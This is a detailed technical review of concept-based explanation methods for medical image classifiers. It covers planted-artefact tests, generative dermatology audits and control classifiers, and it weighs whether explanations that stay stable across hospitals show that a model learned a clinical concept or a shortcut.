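Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three artefacts in training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. In one experiment, a network learned to estimate age from hand X-rays, and the tag appeared only on images of children before puberty. To confirm that the network used the tag, they added it to images the network had placed in other age groups. They counted a network as reliant on the artefact if more than 85% of these images moved to the pre-puberty group, and as normal if fewer than 10% did.

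When the artefact was on the list of tested concepts, TCAV revealed the tag and the stripes but missed the blur. When the list contained only clinical concepts, the concept profiles of networks that relied on the artefact did not differ significantly from those of normal networks, whichever artefact was used. An analyst would then have had no warning of the reliance, although a non-significant difference between short lists doesn't prove that the profiles were the same.

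Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people who knew which artefacts to look for, the median rating of a classifier that relied on artefacts was 2 with TCAV explanations and 4 with predictions alone. Among those who did not, no explanation method led to a clear rejection of such a classifier. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown artefacts, and proposes a score for comparing different types of method on this task.

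Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a misclassified image and look for the smallest combination of concepts that would correct the prediction. They add a weighted sum of CAVs to the image's activation and choose the weights to minimise

error of the new prediction + penalty for large or numerous weights

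The method cannot add a concept that the image already has or remove one that it lacks. The test used 20 networks, each trained on images in which one kind of animal always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow. When such a network misclassified a dog without snow, the correct explanation was that snow was missing. On average, the method ranked the paired concept among its top three for 95% of the mistakes, compared with 4% for a control network trained without such a pairing.

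They then applied the method to a change of hospital. A network had learned to detect pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall, from frontal X-rays taken at the US National Institutes of Health. The Stanford collection also included side views. For all 150 misclassified side views that they sampled, the method identified "lateral view" as the concept whose removal would help most. This diagnosis is believable, but they did not include a control network trained on side views, so the test does not show how often the method would select "lateral view" when something else had caused the mistake.

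Planting an artefact also lets researchers measure a CAV's error directly. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, added timestamps to 1% of the melanomas in ISIC 2019 and compared the same images with and without them. The change in activation gives the true direction of the concept. In every convolutional layer of a VGG-16 network, CAVs from a support vector machine were further from this direction than CAVs computed as a difference of averages, even though the support vector machine CAVs separated the two groups of images better. Selecting the CAV with the highest accuracy can therefore give a less faithful direction.

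The difference of averages has an advantage over a linear classifier because the classifier also uses activations unrelated to the concept to cancel out noise, which separates the examples better but changes the vector's direction. This advantage can disappear if the concept examples are unbalanced, as in the specialist camera example.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) report the planted-artefact test closest to a change of hospital. They trained a VGG-16 network on ISIC 2019 images without any planted artefact. They then explained the same network with nine sets of images in which the dark circular frame of a microscope lens appeared increasingly often on melanomas, raising the correlation between the two from 0.30 to 0.94. The frame was absent from the training images, so the network could not have learned to use it as a sign of melanoma, and the frame's importance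 should have been zero for all nine sets.

The usual methods gave the frame some importance. The score of a linear probe, which measures how well a linear model can read a concept from the activations, rose with the correlation until the frame accounted for 12% of the total importance. The CAV scores stayed high and fluctuated. In a second test, with a timestamp that often accompanied the frame, one type of CAV gave the timestamp between 0.5% and 11% of the importance, depending on the images. Adebayo and colleagues had found few false alarms with TCAV, but correlations in the images used for the explanation can evidently produce them. Two hospitals with the same classifier could get different explanations just because one photographs suspicious lesions differently.

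Rane and colleagues propose ICON, a method that divides the variance of a layer's activations among all concepts and the diagnosis together, and reports how much remains unexplained. When two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the one with the stronger link to the activations. It attributed less than 1% of the variance in the last two layers to the frame for all nine sets of images. In networks that had learned to use the frame, the frame's share of the final output rose with the strength of the planted link, up to 43%.

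The rule for overlaps reduces false alarms, but it could also miss a concept that the network uses if the list includes a stronger one that overlaps with it. ICON also still measures only association. In simulated images with known answers, its error in the second-to-last layer was 0.22 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1, against 0.39 for the next best method. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's results with a targeted test, and did this for a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans. ICON had attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The balanced dataset was also smaller, which may explain part of the drop.

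### Five dermatology classifiers

A veil or an irregular pigment network is part of the lesion, so it is harder to insert or remove than a timestamp. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used generated images to study such features in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023). They examined two academic classifiers (DeepDerm and ModelDerm), two smartphone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), and a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition.

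For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on ordinary photographs. A generator learns to alter an image until the classifier's output changes, while keeping the image realistic and similar to the original. It made two versions of each original, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Two dermatologists compared the versions for 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs without knowing which was which. They noted every difference they saw, first in their own words and later using a list based on those notes.

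Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier. It usually appeared in the malignant version, as a dermatologist would expect. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which it was not trained on. The veil mattered most for the copy of the competition winner. The versions also differed in features of the surrounding skin, such as hair, brown spots, skin grooves and a pink tint. Which version showed these features often depended on the classifier.

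Software can change an image's colour without a generator, so the effect of the pink tint could be tested directly. DeGrave and colleagues shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, matching the pattern in the generated images. A new camera with a slightly pink cast could therefore shift the two classifiers' predictions in opposite directions for the same patient.

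DeGrave and colleagues confirmed only colour in this way. For the other features, the evidence is that two dermatologists saw a difference between images that the classifier treated differently. How often they saw a difference does not measure its effect on the output, because a subtle change can have a large effect and several features can change in the same pair. The study did not use control classifiers, so it is unknown how often its procedure would miss a feature or report a wrong one.

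### Seven adjustable concepts

Rahman and colleagues added such controls in 2026. They trained a diffusion model on dermoscopic images from ISIC 2020. The model turns random noise into an image in many small steps and has seven adjustable inputs, one for each item on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures (visible blood vessels), pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures.

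ISIC 2020 has no expert labels for these concepts, so Rahman and colleagues labelled the training images with CBM-A, a concept bottleneck model trained on derm7pt. They used a second model, CBM-B, trained on the same derm7pt images, to check whether the generated images showed the intended changes.

To test a concept, they raised its input from 0 to 1 while keeping the starting noise, the target colour and the other six inputs fixed. The concept's effect on a classifier is the average change in the classifier's logit over such a sweep. They ran the sweeps from four starting points: the concept values of real benign lesions, those of real melanomas, and an artificial prototype of each.

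In an early version of the generator, between 78.5% and 84.8% of the prototype images had colours outside the range of nearly all real images, because the average colour of the random noise carried over into the finished images. This could have undermined the test, since a classifier might have responded to the odd colours instead of the concepts. Setting the average colour deliberately reduced the share to between 6.6% and 13.3%.

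The inputs were less precise than their names suggest. Four of the seven (pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression structures) raised CBM-B's value for their own concept more than any other input did. The other three, including the veil input, did not. Even the pigmentation input raised CBM-B's veil value by 7.2 standard deviations but its pigmentation value by only 3.2. The effects in this audit therefore reflect everything a sweep changes, not only the named concept.

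### A veil control that had learned something else

To build the first control classifiers, Rahman and colleagues ranked the training images by CBM-A's value for a concept and trained a network to separate the top quarter from the bottom quarter. They made one control for pigmentation and one for the veil. Before running the test, they decided that the audit had to identify the right concept for both controls, from at least three of the four starting points.

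It succeeded with pigmentation at all four and failed with the veil at all four. Sweeping the vascular or the pigmentation input raised the veil control's logit by 4.9, but sweeping the veil input raised it by only 1.2. The audit was invalid by its own rule.

The problem lay largely in the control. ISIC 2020 contains only 41 clear veils, so at most 4% of the roughly 1,130 images in the top quarter can have shown one. The two groups differed by 0.33 standard deviations in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures and −1.12 in pigment network. A network trained to separate them could therefore do so using vascular structures, and its large response to the vascular input suggests that it did.

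TCAV passed this control in six of eight settings, which was enough to pass overall. Its examples of "veil" were the tenth of the images with the highest CBM-A value for that concept. The same value was used to label the control's training images, so "veil" appeared alongside the same other features in both sets. The CAV named "veil" and the control probably both pointed towards vascular structures. They agreed because they shared labels, which neither TCAV nor the control could correct.

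However, the audit's correct result is only partial evidence that the audit works. The veil input never worked well, so the audit might also have failed with a control that had learned to recognise veils.

### Matched controls

Rahman and colleagues then built controls for the four concepts whose inputs worked best. They paired each image that had a high value for the concept with one that had a low value, similar values for the other six concepts, and the same melanoma label. On average, the two images in a training pair differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the target concept and by at most 0.16 in any other concept. A network that learns to tell the two images apart can hardly be using the other six concepts to do so. Each concept had four controls, three with the ResNet-50 architecture and one with ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

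The table shows results for several methods on these controls. The "linear fit" is a regression that predicts a classifier's logit for real images from CBM-B's concept scores and the image's average colour. Its coefficients are the importance values. Captum is the library whose default settings gave scores that were almost all 0 or 1. The last two columns give the average Spearman correlation between the concept profiles of two classifiers.

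| Method | Matched controls identified | Agreement after retraining the same architecture | Agreement between different classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-changing audit | 16 of 16 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| TCAV, Rahman and colleagues' version | 11 of 16 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| TCAV, Captum | 0 of 3 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Linear fit to concept scores | 16 of 16 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

TCAV failed on all four transformers but on only one of the 12 ResNet-50 controls, a pigmentation control. Half of its ResNet-50 settings used a layer followed only by linear steps, where the score cannot vary between images. The result is therefore stronger evidence against TCAV in these layers and architectures than against the method in general. The criteria also differed, because the linear fit only had to give the target the largest coefficient, whereas TCAV also had to reach statistical significance in most of its settings.

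The linear fit got a perfect score, but matching had made the test easier by removing most of the correlations between concepts that could mislead such a method. Those correlations matter for an ordinary melanoma classifier, so the fit may do less well there.

The audit was weakened by using CBM-A's labels for both the generator and the controls. If CBM-A mistook something else for pigmentation, the generator and the control would share the mistake and the test would still succeed. Rahman and colleagues therefore built a second set of controls with labels from CBM-B. The audit identified all 12 controls for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. For regression structures, the researchers found 37 suitable pairs, fewer than the 50 they required.

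The second set makes a shared labelling mistake less likely but does not rule it out, since both models were trained on derm7pt. CBM-B's performance also varied between concepts on PH², which experts at another centre had labelled. It detected streaks, regression structures and veils with AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.92, but distinguished atypical from typical pigment networks with an AUROC of only 0.58. The controls have a known target in the sense that a known model produced the labels. No dermatologist examined the generated images, so it is unclear whether a dermatologist would use the same name for that target.

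### Classifiers trained on shuffled labels

An explanation method should also find no concept effects in a classifier that has not learned its target. To test this, Rahman and colleagues randomly reassigned the melanoma labels of the training images and trained a network on them, so the network could not learn what a melanoma looks like. They required the network's largest concept effect to be less than a quarter of the typical value for real melanoma classifiers.

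The audit easily met this condition, with a ratio of 0.02 compared with 0.83 for TCAV, but the comparison was unfair because the shuffled-label network's logits hardly varied. Their standard deviation was 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers, so any effect measured in logits had to be small. TCAV scores do not shrink when the logits vary less. After Rahman and colleagues divided each effect by the standard deviation of the classifier's logits, the audit's ratio rose to 0.47, which would have failed the rule.

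They therefore trained 17 more networks on shuffled labels and used all 18 as a baseline. Many responded to the sweeps, since a large change in a picture will affect the output of almost any image network. Four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the rule for matched controls, and one as a pigment network detector. In 11 of the 18, pigmentation had the largest effect of the four main inputs.

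A better criterion is the margin by which the target's effect exceeds the next largest effect, divided by the standard deviation of the logits. For all eight pigment network controls, all eight vascular structure controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls, this margin was larger than in every shuffled-label network. It was close to zero for the four regression structure controls, which had counted as successes only because their target narrowly came first. Rahman and colleagues chose this criterion after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested on new controls.

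The baseline also affects how the agreement figures in the table should be interpreted. All classifiers received the same generated images, and the pigmentation sweep changed those images in several ways at once. Some of the 0.72 agreement between classifiers may therefore come from the generator, which would produce similar profiles even for networks that had learned little in common. The linear fit has a similar problem, because every classifier's profile depends on the correlations in the same set of real images.

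### Two methods with different answers

The audit and the linear fit both identified every CBM-A matched control, and both gave similar profiles for different classifiers. But they gave different explanations of the same six ISIC 2020 melanoma classifiers. In the linear fit, vascular structures had the largest coefficient for all six, and regression structures had a negative coefficient. In the audit, pigmentation and regression structures had large positive effects, and vascular structures had almost no effect.

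Rahman and colleagues looked for the cause by relating each change in the logit to the changes that CBM-B measured in the picture. The vascular sweep made blood vessels more visible, which raised the melanoma logit by 0.40 to 1.25. But it also weakened other concepts, which lowered the logit by 0.12 to 0.77. The classifiers probably respond to blood vessels, as the linear fit suggested, but the sweep's side effects hid much of the response. The opposite results for regression structures remain unexplained.

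In the same analysis, the veil accounted for only 3 to 18% of the pigmentation sweep's effect on the melanoma logit, although the sweep strongly increased the veil. Pigmentation and overall colour contributed much more, in similar amounts. In the 31 sweeps where pigmentation changed more than any other concept, the logit still rose by about 2. However, the measured concept changes explained at most 29% of the variation in the logit, so the classifiers may also have responded to something that CBM-B does not measure.

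### From ISIC 2020 to HAM10000

To test whether the results depended on the training data, Rahman and colleagues ran the same sweeps on the six classifiers trained on HAM10000. The table shows the average change in the melanoma logit. The logit's scale varies between classifiers, so the signs of the changes and the order of the concepts are more informative than the exact sizes of the changes.

| Concept input raised | Six ISIC 2020 classifiers | Six HAM10000 classifiers |
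|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | +2.77 | +4.01 |
| Regression structures | +2.17 | +0.53 |
| Vascular structures | +0.29 | −1.08 |

By criteria that Rahman and colleagues fixed in advance, the pigmentation effect was clearly positive in all six HAM10000 classifiers and all 15 ISIC 2020 classifiers (the six in the table and nine more with different random starting values). The effect of regression structures was clearly positive in only one of the six HAM10000 classifiers.

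The pigmentation effect is real, but some shuffled-label networks showed one nearly as large. The effect averaged 1.01 standard deviations of the logits in the first six ISIC 2020 classifiers and 0.23 in the shuffled-label networks. However, the 95th percentile for the shuffled-label networks was 0.88, and one of the six melanoma classifiers did not exceed that value.

The classifiers all responded to pigmentation, but they were not interchangeable. Those trained on HAM10000 had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on other HAM10000 images, but only 0.65 to 0.78 on ISIC 2020 images. They may have performed worse there because of features that the seven inputs do not cover, or because they used the same features differently.

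The transfer test changed the classifiers' training data but not the generator, which was trained only on ISIC 2020. If the generator's pigmentation sweep also changes something else that raises melanoma scores, such as overall darkness, both groups of classifiers would respond to it. Darkness is a plausible candidate because darker generated images raised the melanoma logit even when the concept inputs stayed the same.

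The generated images are also a limited substitute for real ones. They measure only 128 by 128 pixels, which limits how well they can show thin vessels or the fine lines of a pigment network. The ISIC 2020 classifiers separated melanomas from benign lesions with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.91 on real images, but only 0.63 to 0.68 on generated ones. A classifier may therefore respond differently to a sweep than to the same feature in a real image. Repeating the sweeps with a second generator, trained on HAM10000 at a higher resolution, would show which effects depend on the generator.

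## What agreement across hospitals shows about what the model learned

If a classifier's explanation stays the same at a second hospital, it is tempting to conclude that the classifier learned the clinical concept and not an artefact of its training data. The argument has four steps:

1. If the classifier had learned an artefact, that artefact would predict the diagnosis only in the training dataset.
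2. At a new hospital the artefact no longer goes with the diagnosis, so an explanation that depended on it would change.
3. The explanation did not change.
4. The classifier therefore learned the concept.

The best case for this argument is that a disease produces its signs in much the same way everywhere, whereas a scanner's marker appears with the disease only because of how one hospital works. Abdelsamea and colleagues therefore expect the relationship between a disease and its biomarkers to hold across hospitals, devices and populations.

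Testing at a new hospital can also clearly expose an artefact. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks on COVID-19 X-rays collected from publications and websites, and on X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on images from Spain. They had relied partly on laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, because the style of the letters differed between the two training sources. An explanation that depended on these letters would probably not have held for the Spanish images.

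But Abdelsamea and colleagues also warn that researchers have largely not verified whether networks find causes or correlations that happen to be stable. The fourth step requires the network to have found causes, and the first three steps can at most rule out correlations that don't hold at the new hospital.

### A worked example with probabilities

The strength of the argument depends on how likely an artefact was to survive the move. Bayes' rule gives

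odds after the test = odds before the test × (chance of stability if the classifier learned the concept / chance of stability if it learned an artefact)

In this invented example, the analyst starts with even odds.

| Situation | Chance of stability, concept | Chance of stability, artefact | Probability of the concept if the explanation is stable | Probability of the concept if it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
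| The artefact rarely survives the move | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| The artefact often survives the move | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| The explanation cannot change | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | – |

The analyst learns almost nothing from the stable explanation in the second row. A stable result at a third hospital would raise the 0.80 to 0.94 but the 0.53 only to 0.57. Even these figures assume that the artefact's survival at one hospital is unrelated to its survival at the other, which is unlikely if both bought the same equipment.

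The result also depends on the starting odds. If the training data contained an obvious artefact and the analyst saw only a 20% chance that the classifier used the concept, a stable explanation in the first row would raise this to just 50%. There is no general reason to start higher, because networks trained to predict a label exploit spurious correlations just as much as causes (Freiesleben, 2023, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*). The example is also simplified, since a classifier can use the concept and an artefact together.

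### Artefacts that hospitals share

Chest drains are an example of an artefact that can persist across hospitals. Doctors insert these tubes to treat pneumothorax, so a classifier that detects drains mostly finds patients who already have a diagnosis. Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on both CheXpert and the NIH collection in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. The table gives AUROCs for networks trained on 24,000 images.

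| Test collection | All pneumothorax images show a drain | Half show a drain | None shows a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| NIH | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.66 |

The advantage from drains was about twice as large at the new hospital as at the old one. An explanation that named a clinical sign but depended on drains could easily have stayed the same at both hospitals. The comparison does not prove that the model relied on drains, because patients with drains may also have a larger pneumothorax that is easier to see.

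Hospitals can also share practices, such as using one machine for their sickest patients. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used images from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. In their training images, pneumothorax appeared in 219 of 34,439 images from one make and 29 of 34,683 from the other, so it was more than seven times as common with the first. A classifier could use the scanner's noise pattern as a clue, which would still work at any hospital that divided its patients in the same way. CAVs have the same weakness. In the calculation with the specialist camera, two datasets with the same imbalance gave identical CAVs that were equally wrong.

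Some shortcuts are not tied to equipment. In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body in both datasets. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a network can use sex as a clue at both. Differences in how patients were positioned also appeared in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance, and that testing at another hospital may not be enough to expose shortcuts.

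Researchers can address this by choosing a second hospital, or a subset of its images, where the suspected artefact is absent or reversed. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) does this for drains. In the training images, 75% of pneumothorax cases had a drain, but the test images contained equal numbers of all four combinations of drain and pneumothorax, so a drain gave no information about the diagnosis. If an explanation named the visible edge of the collapsed lung, and this sign was equally important with and without drains, drains would be a much less plausible source of the explanation. In the worked example, choosing such images lowers the probability that the artefact produces a stable explanation from 0.7 towards 0.2.

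A network that becomes less accurate when an artefact is present has not necessarily learned to rely on it. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests networks on images where the artefact is equally common in both classes, on images without it, and on images from other sources. When the artefact was artificial noise, even networks trained without it became much less accurate on images that contained it.

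The artefact labels may also be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues describe five X-rays that stood out when they inspected their data by eye, and three of these showed a drain although software had labelled them as having none. Five unusual images cannot give an error rate, but if such mistakes are common, a test set labelled "drain-free" would contain many images with drains. The approach also works only for artefacts that someone suspects, because a profile of clinical concepts may look normal when a network relies on something else, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

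### Explanations that would have matched anyway

The second step also assumes that the explanation could have changed. TCAV scores computed just before a linear last layer cannot change with the images, and neither can the weights of a concept bottleneck model. They are stable with probability 1 whatever the classifier learned, so the probability in the table stays at 0.50.

An analyst can check for this before involving a second hospital, for example by computing the explanation for a very different set of images, such as the first hospital's photographs with a strong colour cast. If the values do not change at all, the analyst needs another layer or another measure. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the analyst can multiply each weight by the concept's predicted value, which depends on the images.

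### Concepts that always occur together

Even if an analyst could exclude every artefact, the classifier might have learned a different clinical sign from the one in the explanation. Nicolson and colleagues showed an extreme case with a version of their generated shapes dataset in which an object was red if and only if it was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for the same concept. More datasets with the same pairing would give the same result, so an explanation based on either concept could be stable.

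Freiesleben describes the philosopher Florian Boge's term for this, "functional concept proxies". These are representations that can stand in for a concept in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. If veils nearly always occur with irregular pigmentation, a direction that responds only to the pigmentation can serve as a proxy for "veil". Because the disease links the two signs, the proxy could work in every hospital.

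The informative images show lesions with only one of the two signs, either a veil with regular pigmentation or irregular pigmentation without a veil. An analyst would learn more about the name from fifty of each than from thousands of typical melanomas. Rahman and colleagues used the same principle for their matched control classifiers. If no hospital has enough of these images, the analyst can report the two signs as a single group, which is less specific but avoids crediting one sign with the other's effect.

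### Concepts that the classifier recognises but does not use

Some measures of stability, such as the accuracy of a CAV at two hospitals, test only whether the model recognizes a concept. A TCAV score also takes the model's output into account, but it may reflect another feature that tends to appear with the concept. Changing the concept in the image and checking whether the output changes gives better evidence that the model uses it.

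In the COVID-19 study, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the networks' output. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers had a significantly larger effect, so editing alone did not explain the result. In another test, moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, which suggests that the networks used the patient's position.

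An analyst could repeat such an edit on images from both hospitals. If, at both hospitals, adding a veil raised the melanoma output more than a similar change elsewhere on the skin did, the classifier would probably be using something about the veil. Editing a veil cleanly is much harder than moving a letter, as the generated skin images showed when they failed to control the veil reliably.

### Tests that miss a real change

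The third step, that the explanation did not change, is often based on a test that found no significant difference. With few images, this is weak evidence. Suppose each hospital has 40 melanomas and the TCAV score is 0.8 at both. Even if the CAV has no error, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±0.18, so the true score at the second hospital could be 0.65. Narrowing the interval to ±0.10 would take about 123 melanomas from each hospital.

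A noisy test also weakens the evidence in the best case of the worked example. If the test misses 70% of real changes and wrongly reports a change in 5% of stable cases, the chance of finding no change is 0.90 when the classifier learned the concept and 0.75 when it learned the artefact. Finding no change then raises the probability that the classifier learned the concept to only 0.55, compared with 0.80 for a perfect test.

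Large studies can miss changes too, if they average over different conditions. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on images from Stanford and Hanoi. Their explanations were heat maps, not concepts. For each map they calculated

enrichment = share of the heat map inside the chest / share of the picture that the chest covers

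so a map spread evenly over the picture scores 1. For one of the networks, a DenseNet-121, the median enrichment over all findings changed by only about −0.01 at each new site, and neither change was significant. But when Chapagai and colleagues looked at each finding separately, the maps were significantly less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. For an enlarged heart at Stanford, the change was −0.23. The overall figure had hidden these changes because the hospitals had different mixes of findings.

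An analyst can guard against both problems by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter and calling an explanation stable only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Each concept and diagnosis needs its own interval.

### Changes that do not come from an artefact

A changed explanation is not reliable evidence of an artefact either, because two hospitals may define the diagnosis differently. *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?* (2020) tested two published COVID-19 classifiers on outside data, and they did far worse than on their own data. Part of the outside data came from Emory University, which labelled patients by a PCR test, and some patients who tested positive had normal X-rays. In such a hospital, fewer "COVID-19" images contain hazy areas in the lungs. A TCAR score for haziness, which measures how often the network detects the concept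 in images of a class, would therefore fall even if the classifier responded to haziness exactly as before.

An analyst can test this explanation by relabelling the images. When DeGrave and colleagues counted Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, the loss of performance remained. A difference in labels therefore did not explain the loss, and this result strengthened their case that the model relied on shortcuts.

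The patients or the images may also differ. The Hanoi X-rays were all taken from back to front, while 38% of the NIH test images were taken from front to back. Changes in disease frequency can alter a pooled explanation by changing which cases are averaged, as they did for the heat maps. If the disease itself looks different, a correct explanation should change. Abdelsamea and colleagues warn that forcing a model to ignore every difference between populations could remove information that helps with diagnosis.

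If each hospital trains its own classifier, chance in training is another possible cause. *Can We Trust Concept-Based ECG Explanations?* (Jennah, Indjaren and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with heart recordings instead of images. The study used one compact network and 84 day-long recordings from a single database, so it can show that such a problem occurs but not how common it is. Its very low p-values come from 200 CAVs computed on the same data and network, and do not reflect variation between patients.

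The network detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Jennah and colleagues computed TCAV scores for three concepts, such as irregular spacing between beats, in three layers. They checked for confounding by recomputing each CAV without recordings of atrial fibrillation, so that the CAV could not simply separate that diagnosis from other rhythms. Six of the nine results remained significant and kept their direction.

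They next retrained the network four times on the same data with different random starting values. Four of the six results that had passed the confounding check were significant in the opposite direction in at least two of the retrained networks. The other two, both from the earliest layer, held in all five networks. Jennah and colleagues' rule counts a result as reproduced only if all five networks agree, but as reversed if just one disagrees. Requiring two to disagree would still leave the same four reversals. They also count a third result as reproduced, but it does not meet their rule because it was not significant in the original network.

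Explanations can vary between training runs even at one hospital, so two hospitals comparing separately trained classifiers need to know how large that variation is. If the difference between the hospitals is no larger, it is not evidence of an artefact. When both hospitals install the same classifier, the weights are identical, so training runs cannot cause a difference.

### Reading the explanation together with accuracy

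*Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021) uses explanations to check whether X-ray models attend to the lesion, and also tests whether the models remain accurate at other hospitals. Together, the two checks have four possible results.

| Explanation | Accuracy | Plausible causes | Useful next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | The classifier learned the concept, a companion sign or a shared artefact | Images where the suspected artefact is absent or reversed |
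| Stable | Falls | The threshold no longer fits, the images or labels are worse, or the explanation cannot change | AUROC, relabelled images, and a test of whether the explanation can change |
| Changes | Stable | The classifier relies on a different mix of useful features, or the explanation is noisy | Repeated CAVs, and edits to the concepts whose importance changed |
| Changes | Falls | An artefact no longer works, or the disease or its images look different | Adding or removing the suspected artefact in otherwise identical images |

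When a classifier's accuracy and its explanations are both stable across hospitals, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Chapagai and colleagues show why for networks that end in average pooling and one linear layer, where the values in the usual heat map average to the class score minus a constant. The map shows the location of the same evidence that produced the score. If an artefact shared across hospitals keeps the classifier accurate, it may also keep the explanation stable.

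When accuracy falls but the explanation stays stable, the cause can be as harmless as a badly set threshold. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 detected only 0.8% of cases of fluid in the lungs, down from 42.4% at NIH, because the threshold from NIH was far too high. It still ranked the patients reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for this finding. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a bad threshold cannot explain why IAIA-BL's AUROC for margin types fell while its heat maps stayed on the breast mass.

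In the chest X-ray study, explanations also changed both when performance fell and when it improved. At Stanford, heat maps for five of the six findings became less concentrated on the chest, and the network's average AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.82. In Hanoi, the maps for four findings also became less concentrated on the chest, but the average AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, probably in part because five radiologists had agreed on the labels. A hospital that treated every change in the maps as a sign of worse overall performance would have been wrong in Hanoi.

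The maps did not reliably identify individual errors either. In Hanoi, positive predictions were somewhat more likely to be correct when their maps were more concentrated on the chest. At NIH, such predictions were slightly less likely to be correct, after adjusting for the network's confidence. Adding enrichment to an error detector calibrated at NIH therefore made the detector worse in Hanoi. The relationship probably changed largely because the mix of findings differed, so the change does not show that the network had begun to use different features.

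### Four meanings of learning a concept

The conclusion that a classifier "learned the concept" can mean several things, and each needs a different test.

| Meaning | Test | What agreement between hospitals adds |
|---|---|---|
| The activations separate images with and without the concept | A fixed CAV on labelled images from both hospitals | Evidence that the separation still works, perhaps because of a companion feature |
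| The decision uses the concept | Changing or removing the concept's direction and measuring the output | Evidence of similar use, if the result was able to change |
| The output responds correctly when only the concept changes | Edited images, with unrelated edits as a control | Evidence that the same edit works on different patients and cameras |
| The classifier handles the concept in all its usual forms | Labelled images that cover different devices, skin tones and stages of disease | Direct evidence, but only for the forms present at those hospitals |

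Freiesleben's account covers the first two meanings. He says part of a model represents a concept if it activates when the concept is present and if removing or altering that part changes the concept's role in the prediction.

A related account by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) adds the possibility of error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) summarises her three criteria, which she developed for language models: the activations carry information about a property, the system uses that information, and the activations can misrepresent the property. In dermatology, for example, an ordinary bluish mole might activate the "veil" direction and raise the melanoma score as a real veil would. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the third criterion is unnecessary, because representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain a system's behaviour.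 Either way, a hospital can use mistakes like the one with the bluish mole to check whether the direction is correctly labelled.

A classifier can also use a concept incorrectly. For example, it might lower the melanoma score when a veil appears, or respond to a veil only if the lesion is dark. An analyst can detect such errors by editing the image and comparing the classifier's response with the clinical evidence.

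The last meaning comes closest to what a doctor would expect from a colleague who knows what a veil is. Freiesleben notes that learning a concept is a matter of degree. For example, a child may be able to add positive numbers but not negative ones. A classifier could likewise recognise and correctly use veils on pale skin but miss them on dark skin. If two clinics use the same model of dermoscope and see mostly pale-skinned patients, even perfect agreement between the classifier's explanations at both clinics is no evidence of how well it works on dark skin.
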